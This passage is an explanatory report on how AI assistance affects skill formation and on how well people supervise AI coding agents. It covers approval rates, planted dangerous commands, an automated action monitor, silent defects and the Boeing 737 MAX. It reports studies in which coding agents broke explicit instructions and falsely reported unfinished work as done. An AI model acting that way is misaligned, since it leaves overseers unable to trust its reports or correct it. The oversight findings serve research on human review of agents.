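| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but the adjusted results showed no clear lasting gain. These doctors were still learning their job over roughly two years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

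The experienced Norwegian doctors are a cleaner comparison with the Polish doctors. Their odds ratio, comparing after with before, was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89, so a smaller fall, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, would be compatible with both results. The Polish doctors also switched between days with and without AI, and may have searched less carefully on the days without it out of habit, whereas the Norwegian doctors lost it altogether and had time to readjust.

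The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. On present evidence, AI may change how hard doctors look when it is switched off, but it probably doesn't reduce an experienced doctor's skill within a few months.

The detection rate also doesn't show whether doctors are finding the most important growths. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors found more large adenomas in the examinations without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor could keep the same detection rate while getting worse at finding serious ones. But Okumura and colleagues didn't assign patients at random, and distraction would be an effect of using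 AI during the examination, not evidence that doctors had lost skill.

### Learning a skill with AI

The evidence that AI can stop a skill from forming is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, with 52 mostly junior software developers. All of them knew the programming language Python but were new to Trio, a library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once.

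The developers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could produce the correct code at any time. The others had web search and documentation, according to Engineer's Codex, a newsletter for programmers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told them to expect the quiz, but also to work as fast as possible.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who wrote the code by hand averaged 67%. Engineer's Codex reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

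The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and explaining errors. Anthropic suggests that the hand-coding group learned to debug by making more mistakes with Trio and having to fix them. An operator who supervises AI-written code especially needs this skill.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group by how they used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
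|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a few questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

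The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the hand-coding group, while the other 12 averaged about 33%. AI may do no harm to people who use it to understand the code, or, since the developers chose their own methods, the ones who asked good questions may have been stronger programmers to begin with. The 86% comes from only two people.

Asking the AI only about concepts seems to be the habit most worth copying. More participants used this method than any other, and it was nearly as fast as any except full delegation. The trial shows fairly convincingly that unrestricted AI help reduced learning on average, but it doesn't show that a developer who switched from a lower-scoring method in the table to a higher-scoring one would score higher.

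### Does the lost learning come back?

Anthropic's quiz came straight after the task, so it couldn't show whether the gap would close. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes an experiment in which 55 programming students took a quiz immediately and again 48 hours later. The students who used AI wrote better code, scoring 89% against 69% for those without it. But they remembered less about it, scoring 41% on the first quiz against the other group's 53%. The gap was the same two days later, so the AI group had learned less in the first place rather than forgotten faster.

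One likely reason is that they had spent less time on the work. On the third task, the students without AI worked for an average of 11.4 minutes, and those with it for 5.9. The AI group evidently didn't use much of the time saved to study the code, since 12 of its 29 students couldn't recall a single line they had submitted.

AI may also affect how long people are willing to work at a difficult task. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI. Once it was gone, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. Someone who has just lost an easy source of answers may be unwilling to work for them, and that could wear off by the next day, so the results don't necessarily show a loss of ability.

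In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final round. That comparison probably overstates the harm, because people who struggle with a puzzle are more likely to ask for help. But the paper's explanation, that help harms skill when it replaces a person's own reasoning, fits the patterns in Anthropic's trial well.

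### From assistants to agents

Most of these experiments used chat assistants. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a chatbot. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web-based variation on noughts and crosses with a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines.

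The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. The questions covered which functions the code contained and what would happen if a particular line changed. The agent users had built more accurate websites in less time, but they understood them considerably less. The agent had shown them each edit for approval and summarised its work, but reviewing the changes wasn't an adequate substitute for writing them. Students who pasted in the task description as a prompt, or accepted edits automatically, tended to understand the least.

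Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add three features with only the restricted chatbot. The agent users did slightly better on average, because starting from better websites roughly made up for their poorer understanding. Once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the starting websites, the agent users did worse.

With the agent, students with weaker programming backgrounds built websites as accurate as those of stronger students, but understood them less. An employer or teacher who saw only the finished work couldn't tell the weaker students from the stronger ones. Both groups in the experiment had AI, so it can't show how agents compare with no AI. It also measured understanding of one program, not programming skill in general, and used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A stronger agent would leave the student less to do, which would probably widen the gap.

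### When AI helps people learn

AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews earlier trials, including one from 2023 in which 69 children and teenagers learned Python over ten sessions. Those with an AI code generator did far better during training. When tested without it immediately afterwards, they scored 61.3% and the others scored 62.9%, which is effectively no difference. A week later, they may have been slightly better at modifying code.

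In another trial, 95 students reviewed unfamiliar material on construction engineering. Students who used AI with a structured way of asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on a test without AI than students who used lecture slides. That gain would move an average student to about the 80th percentile. Students who used AI without guidance gained almost nothing, so the benefit can depend on how the learner uses the tool.

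A teacher can also build this into the tool. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers AI tutors that instructors set up for their own courses. Some withheld the final answer to a practice problem, and one helped students debug Python without writing any graded code. A coding agent at work, by contrast, is usually meant to finish the task with as little effort from the user as possible.

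### The missing years

None of the trials ran long enough to show what happens to a programmer who uses AI every day for five years. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2025, using the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. A practice pattern linked to AI use was associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of major international contests. Perhaps strong programmers use AI to practise more effectively, or the contests select people who would have improved anyway. Because users chose how to practise, the records can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

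*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this gap is hard to fill. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups for a short time. AI companies' usage records cover a huge number of people, but they capture finished work, which people can produce without learning anything.

There is even less evidence on recovery. None of these studies measured a loss of skill and then followed the same people to see whether it came back. The Norwegian trial included a period of unassisted work after the AI was removed, but it found no loss of skill. The pilot studies make it likely that recent practice restores hand control, but they don't show how much practice that takes or whether navigation and fault-finding return as easily. The developers who delegated their Trio work to AI have no earlier skill to restore, so they would have to learn Trio for the first time,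 probably while responsible for code that already depends on it.

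## How do people supervise AI agents, and how often do they catch a bad action?

A developer who lets AI write the code still has to decide whether to accept the next command an agent proposes. Records of real coding sessions show how people make these decisions, but they are poor evidence of how well people make them, because nobody has a list of the actions that should have been stopped. Researchers therefore run experiments in which they plant the bad actions themselves. In the two experiments closest to a programmer's work, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands and fixed about two in five hidden errors.

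### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code asked permission before each action unless the person changed the setting. The study divides the work into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the person interrupts it.

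People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced people. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step as they gain experience, and instead let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

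This is plausible, but a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean better supervision. People who approve every action can object at each prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, they would interrupt somewhat more even if their supervision hadn't improved. Experienced people may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. And many interruptions have little to do with errors. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, people either had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

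Most turns leave little time to interrupt, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. Few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes, so on these turns the operator probably relies on the agent to stop by itself or checks the result afterwards.

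Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps the operator only if the agent asks at the right moments, and Anthropic cautions that it may not. An agent that misunderstands the task but has no doubts won't ask at all. Most of Claude Code's reasons for stopping concerned how to do the work. In 35% of stops it offered a choice between approaches, while in only 11% it sought approval or confirmation before an action. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic's own model sorted the reasons.

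Independent data show about the same rate of interruption. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had chosen to log publicly. The developers interrupted 4.5% of turns. They objected to finished work about ten times as often, in 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting that something didn't work.

Baumann and colleagues also found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding, which compared questions with interruptions, because interruptions are rare too. The samples also differ. The users in Baumann and colleagues' study were early adopters who had installed a tool to publish their sessions, and about 31% of those sessions used agents other than Claude Code.

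All this pushing back shows that people look at what the agent produces, but not how much they miss. In 41% of the sessions in *SWE-chat*, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. According to an automated scanner, code from these sessions introduced about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code that people wrote themselves. The difference may come partly from the kinds of project people hand over completely, but it suggests that people miss a good many errors.

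### Who corrects the agent?

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 coding-agent sessions, some of them from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In 23%, it misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature was finished when it didn't run.

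The outcome was visible in only 1,504 episodes. In 91% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in nearly 6%, and the agent corrected itself in 3%. The last figure is low partly because Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer had complained about it. If the agent noticed a broken test and repaired it before anyone objected, the episode didn't count.

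The same rule leaves out every error that nobody noticed, so the figures are good evidence that developers do a lot of correcting, but they can't be used to estimate the share of errors developers catch. Most of the problems people noticed were minor. In 90.5% of them, the only consequences were extra effort or reduced trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that the agents are safe, because developers were correcting the problems before they could spread.

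Over the period, developers had to object less often per message, but a growing share of the problems involved agents disobeying instructions or giving false reports of their work. False reports are especially troublesome for an operator who checks afterwards, because the agent's summary is the easiest thing to check.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users accepted 97% of the agent's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and warned of approval fatigue.

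An approval rate can't show by itself that people have stopped paying attention. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. More generally, suppose a share $h$ of requests are harmful, the reviewer stops a harmful request with probability $d$, and rejects a harmless one with probability $f$. The approval rate is then

$$A = (1-h)(1-f) + h(1-d)$$

Very different reviewers can produce the same number:

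| Reviewer | Harmful requests | Harmless requests rejected | Harmful requests stopped | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Rejects 3% of requests at random | Any share | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Mostly rejects for convenience or taste | 0.1% | 3% | 14% | 97% |

If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who rejected only the harmful ones would approve 99.9% of requests. An approval rate of 97% would then mean that people mostly reject requests for reasons unrelated to danger, perhaps because they would rather do the step differently.

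Anthropic notes that people rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, against 3% of its single requests. This comparison is better evidence, because the same people use the same agent and evidently do object to some of what it proposes. A plan is also easy to object to, since it is written in ordinary language and comes before any work has been done. But plans probably deserve rejection more often. A person can dislike the general approach to a task and still have no complaint about the command that lists the files in a folder. A high rejection rate for plans also doesn't show that people would spot one dangerous step in an otherwise sensible plan.

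Agents take many actions without asking anyone for approval. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These choices are clearer evidence of impatience with prompts than the 97% figure, because people had to take extra steps to make them.

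### The planted commands

To find $d$, the share of harmful requests that people stop, someone has to know which requests are harmful. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.)

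The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, a separate AI model that reviews an agent's actions, and it stopped 937, or 89%. The two sets of results overlap as follows:

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

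If either the testers or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%). That is six more than the check's 937 (89.0%) and 800 more than the testers' 143.

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses, but the testers did worse on the commands that the check missed. They stopped only 5% of the 116 commands that it let through, compared with 15% of those it stopped. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116, not six. Some commands probably looked harmless to both. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to assume that a person will make up for the weaknesses of an automated reviewer.

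Testers also stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the vigilance decrement that Mackworth found with his clock, or like automation complacency after a long run of harmless requests. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start.

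The experiment is large enough that, allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate for such testers would be between about 12% and 16%. Developers at work may behave differently. The testers had no code of their own to lose and might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm, while someone working on a live customer database has more reason to read the prompt. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a real session can run to far more than 50 prompts.

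Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result when it made the automated check the default, so it had a commercial reason to want people to do badly. The detailed counts make the result more credible, but someone else still needs to repeat the experiment. In its earlier article, Anthropic conceded that switching to the check was arguably a step backwards for a person who carefully approves every action. The experiment suggests that few people are that careful, at least when the work isn't their own.

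Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. These sessions come from people doing their own work, but they are weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own settings and the safety systems may flag different kinds of session under each.

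### When people catch more

An independent experiment found that people stopped a much higher share. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated personal assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the person's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

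The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones and approved 94% of the necessary ones. Across all 18 actions, they approved about 73%. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their decisions, or about eight seconds per action.

There are several likely reasons why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers:

- Seven of the 18 actions were out of bounds, so looking for them paid off quickly. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones.
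- The prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount of money or the recipient. A programmer usually sees a command and has to work out what it would do.
- The whole task took about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough for people to stop reading.

The experiment measured how often people blocked unrequested actions, which aren't necessarily bad. For example, 30 of the 34 people were happy for the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight. Leaving out that call, people blocked 68% of the unrequested actions. Still, about a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

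Another 35 people first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each kind of action, they could allow it, forbid it, or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the assistant still prompted them for most decisions. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided every action case by case. Writing rules may have made them feel protected, but that is a guess. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others, so the groups may have differed from the start.

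The two experiments suggest that no single detection rate applies to all human review. People seem to do reasonably well when they review a few clear decisions, some of them obviously questionable, and badly when they review a long series of technical decisions that are nearly all fine. Supervising a coding agent is usually much closer to the second situation.

### Approval fatigue

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

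"Fatigue" may not be the right word for all of this, because a break would help a tired reviewer but not one who has decided that reading isn't worth the time. Many of the practitioners were choosing which requests to read closely. More than three-quarters said they paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. With that strategy, they should catch bad actions that look dangerous, but not those that look routine.

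Even a careful reader may not be able to tell. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems between agents and people's files, and found that user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the person had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given enough information to judge. A request to run a setup script, for example, shows the script's name but nothing about what is inside it. An operator who reads every word of such a prompt still lacks the information needed for veto power. (The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often approval fails.)

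Knowing about the dangers of agents doesn't seem to make people review their actions much more closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't.

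The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more casually. They suggest that informed developers may focus on watching the agent and interrupting it, which would fit Anthropic's field data. Alternatively, people who have made more careless approvals may have run into more incidents of their own.

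Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as the others to often approve some type of action with little scrutiny (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). This may be because developers can read a code change at any time, whereas they have to respond to an approval prompt in the middle of other work and predict what the action will do. But a command that deletes data or sends a password elsewhere may leave no trace in the code, so even a careful code review can miss it.

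### Finding the error in finished work

Code review has its own problem, the silent defect, which is a fault that the automatic tests don't catch. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find such defects in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious fault that made the tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right.

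One task was to add up what each gym member owed. The silent defect was a failure to subtract refunds, so a member charged $20 and refunded $20 would still appear to owe $20. Anyone who tried that case would see the error at once, but someone who only reran the task's example wouldn't.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. They didn't fail for want of trying. In nearly every case they did some checking beyond the required tests, but it often wasn't the right kind:

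| How far the participant got | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Two more defects were fixed without a targeted check, which makes 28.)

The biggest drop came between the first two rows. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what it should look for. Most surprisingly, in five cases people had output in front of them that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

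People who missed a defect usually felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. These developers could truthfully have told a manager that they had checked the code, but that would have revealed almost nothing about whether it was right. How thoroughly people thought they had checked was slightly more informative. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed.

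More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39%, and the seven advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Practice at delegating doesn't seem to substitute for knowing how to program, though the groups were small and people rated their own skill.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure makes people more careful. When a silent defect came directly after a task with an obvious fault, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. A single success may have been enough to restore their trust. But those 11 tasks came from six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the defect. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, though, seeing the obvious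 fault first didn't improve performance, since participants fixed about two in five silent defects whether that fault came earlier or later in the round.

They improved from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. Their checks were better targeted in the second half, but no more frequent. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from getting used to the tasks.

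The experiment was easier than real work in one respect, because the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks. A developer whose agent makes a serious mistake once a month has less reason to look for it. The experiment was harder in other respects, because real developers know their own projects, can take longer, and often have colleagues and better tests to back them up. The 39% is best taken as evidence that passing tests and a reviewer's confidence are weak signs of correct code, not as the rate at which professionals miss errors.

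*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Scientists who program seem to do something similar. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 53% said they checked AI-written code by running it, while 19% said they read it. Running the code is a sensible first step, but it may not reveal a defect that causes no visible error.

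### The strain of supervising

Supervising an agent is tiring even for people who like using one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of the whole sample said both. The activities that they most often found demanding all involved checking work they hadn't done themselves:

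| Activity | Developers who found it very or extremely demanding |
|---|---|
| Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written | 59% |
| Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents | 58% |
| Not knowing whether the output was correct and complete | 57% |

These answers are compatible. An agent can replace three hours of a developer's typing with one hour of reading, which is less work but more demanding. The time saved may not last if people take on more as a result. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said that being able to do more made them feel obliged to do more, and that they still had to check every line because they would answer for it.

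The volume of code makes this worse. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. Half said they sometimes let through code they only partly understood, because rewriting it would have taken too long, and 46% worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own.

Developers who found it more demanding to watch an agent while doing other things were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't understand, though the correlation is weak (0.24). The strain may lead people to approve code they can't follow, or difficulty following the code may make supervision more of a strain. The second explanation would fit beginners especially well. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a 2026 industry survey in which less experienced developers reported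 both the largest productivity gains from coding agents and the most difficulty reviewing their output.

The survey can't show how common any of this is among developers in general. Wu and colleagues recruited mostly through social media and referrals, and discarded about two-thirds of the submissions because they were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or apparently written by bots. The answers are also self-reports, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were often wrong about how well they had checked. People probably know better whether they are tired than whether they have missed something, so the survey is more reliable on strain than on the quality of supervision.

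## When can the operator still stop the machine?

Few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command, but any of them could have. The prompt stayed open until they answered, and they didn't need anyone's permission to refuse. Many operators have less control, and may see exactly what is going wrong without being able to prevent it.

To veto a machine's action, an operator needs time, knowledge, authority and a working control. The operator has to know what to do about the problem, and using the control has to leave things in a safe condition. If each of these four conditions held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$). In practice they affect one another. An operator with less time usually also knows less, and a machinist whose employer has locked the override dial has lost both the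 authority and the control.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw up a similar list from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They say overseers need to understand the system, see what it does, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. They find that companies building agents mostly supply the means to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglect what overseers need to understand and observe the system. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

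### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. In both, the pilots had full authority over the aircraft and several minutes to act, but they couldn't stop its software from pushing the nose down.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also use the stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

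According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS acted when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and even one of the aircraft's two sensors showed a steep angle. The pilots could stop or reverse its trim adjustments with electric switches on their control wheels. But MCAS started again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle, so a single broken sensor could set it off repeatedly.

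Before the first crash, pilots were largely unaware that MCAS existed, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a passage that the aviation site AirInsight quotes, the House report says Boeing obtained approval for a redesign of MCAS in 2016, and within hours asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew manual. The FAA agreed. (The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules.)

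Pilots had a general procedure for a stabiliser that moved by itself. The procedure was to hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, and flip two cut-out switches. The switches disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS but also took away the pilots' own electric trim. After that, they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser.

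The fault occurred on three flights, and one of them landed safely. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia took off with a replacement sensor that read about 20 degrees higher than the other one. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew what to do. The captain turned the switches off, turned them back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and turned them off again. The crew flew the rest of the way using the hand wheel. But the captain's entry in the maintenance log didn't mention the moving stabiliser or the switches.

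The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft without this information. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement with their electric trim, but only partly for the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

By the time of the second crash, near Ejere in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the FAA had ordered a description of the repeated nose-down movements added to the manual, with instructions for pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian Airlines crew flipped the switches after MCAS had acted twice. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level.

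Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains why the hand wheel didn't solve this. The force of the air can make the wheel nearly impossible to turn, especially at high speed and while a pilot is pulling back on the control column. The engines were still at take-off thrust. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder recorded two brief uses of the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had turned its power back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the nose dropped.

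| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air, 29 October | Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to try the switches twice | Minutes, but with more than three new movements to counter each minute | About six minutes in the air |
| Knowledge | From the third pilot | Not told about MCAS or the previous day's solution | Had the revised procedure |
| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Control | Switches and hand wheel worked | Electric trim gave only temporary relief | Switches stopped MCAS, but the crew couldn't correct the trim by hand |

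The Ethiopian crew might have saved the aircraft by acting in a different order. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that pilots following the revised procedure would have used the electric trim to reduce the forces on the controls before relying on the hand wheel. Leaving the automatic throttle connected also made things worse. These criticisms are fair, but they mean that the cut-out switches worked well only after the pilots had undone most of what MCAS had done, using the same motor that the switches disconnected.

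Boeing had assumed that pilots would manage this. Its simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but didn't simulate the broken sensor that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Unlike the test pilots, the airline pilots had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first. A warning that the two angle sensors disagreed might have helped, but according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it didn't work on most of the fleet.

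The time allowance was optimistic too. Federal guidance assumes pilots will respond to this kind of failure within four seconds. In one of Boeing's own simulator sessions, a test pilot took more than ten, and described the result as "catastrophic". This is a single case, but the test pilot presumably knew the aircraft better than most airline crews.

### A time budget for an AI agent

An operator supervising an AI agent seldom has to act within four seconds, but the agent may produce more actions than anyone can read. Suppose $n$ agents each take $a$ actions an hour, and a person needs $s$ seconds to review one action. The share of the person's hour that reviewing takes up is

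$$\frac{n \times a \times s}{3600}$$

Once this passes 100%, one person can no longer read everything. Take an agent that acts every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour. (This is an illustrative figure, since some commands finish instantly and others run for minutes.)

| Review time per action | One agent | Two agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 33% | 67% | 167% |
| 8 seconds | 53% | 107% | 267% |
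| 15 seconds | 100% | 200% | 500% |
| 30 seconds | 200% | 400% | 1,000% |

In Yan's experiment, where the prompts were in plain language, people took roughly eight seconds on each one. At that speed, one person could just about keep up with one agent but not with two. If each action takes 30 seconds to understand, which seems more realistic for an unfamiliar command, a single agent acts twice as fast as the person can read. On auto-approve, the reviewer falls steadily behind, and after four hours they are reading about commands that ran two hours earlier, too late to veto them.

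Approval prompts avoid this problem by making the agent wait, which costs speed. If the agent works for $g$ seconds on each action and then waits $s$ seconds for an answer, one reviewer is fully occupied once the number of agents reaches

$$n = 1 + \frac{g}{s}$$

If an agent takes 15 seconds to prepare each action and then waits while a reviewer spends 15 seconds checking it, one reviewer can keep up with two agents. Adding a third would not increase total output, because the reviewer can still approve at most 240 actions an hour. An employer who pays for five agents will want the reviewer to read faster or stop approving each action, since either change would immediately increase output.

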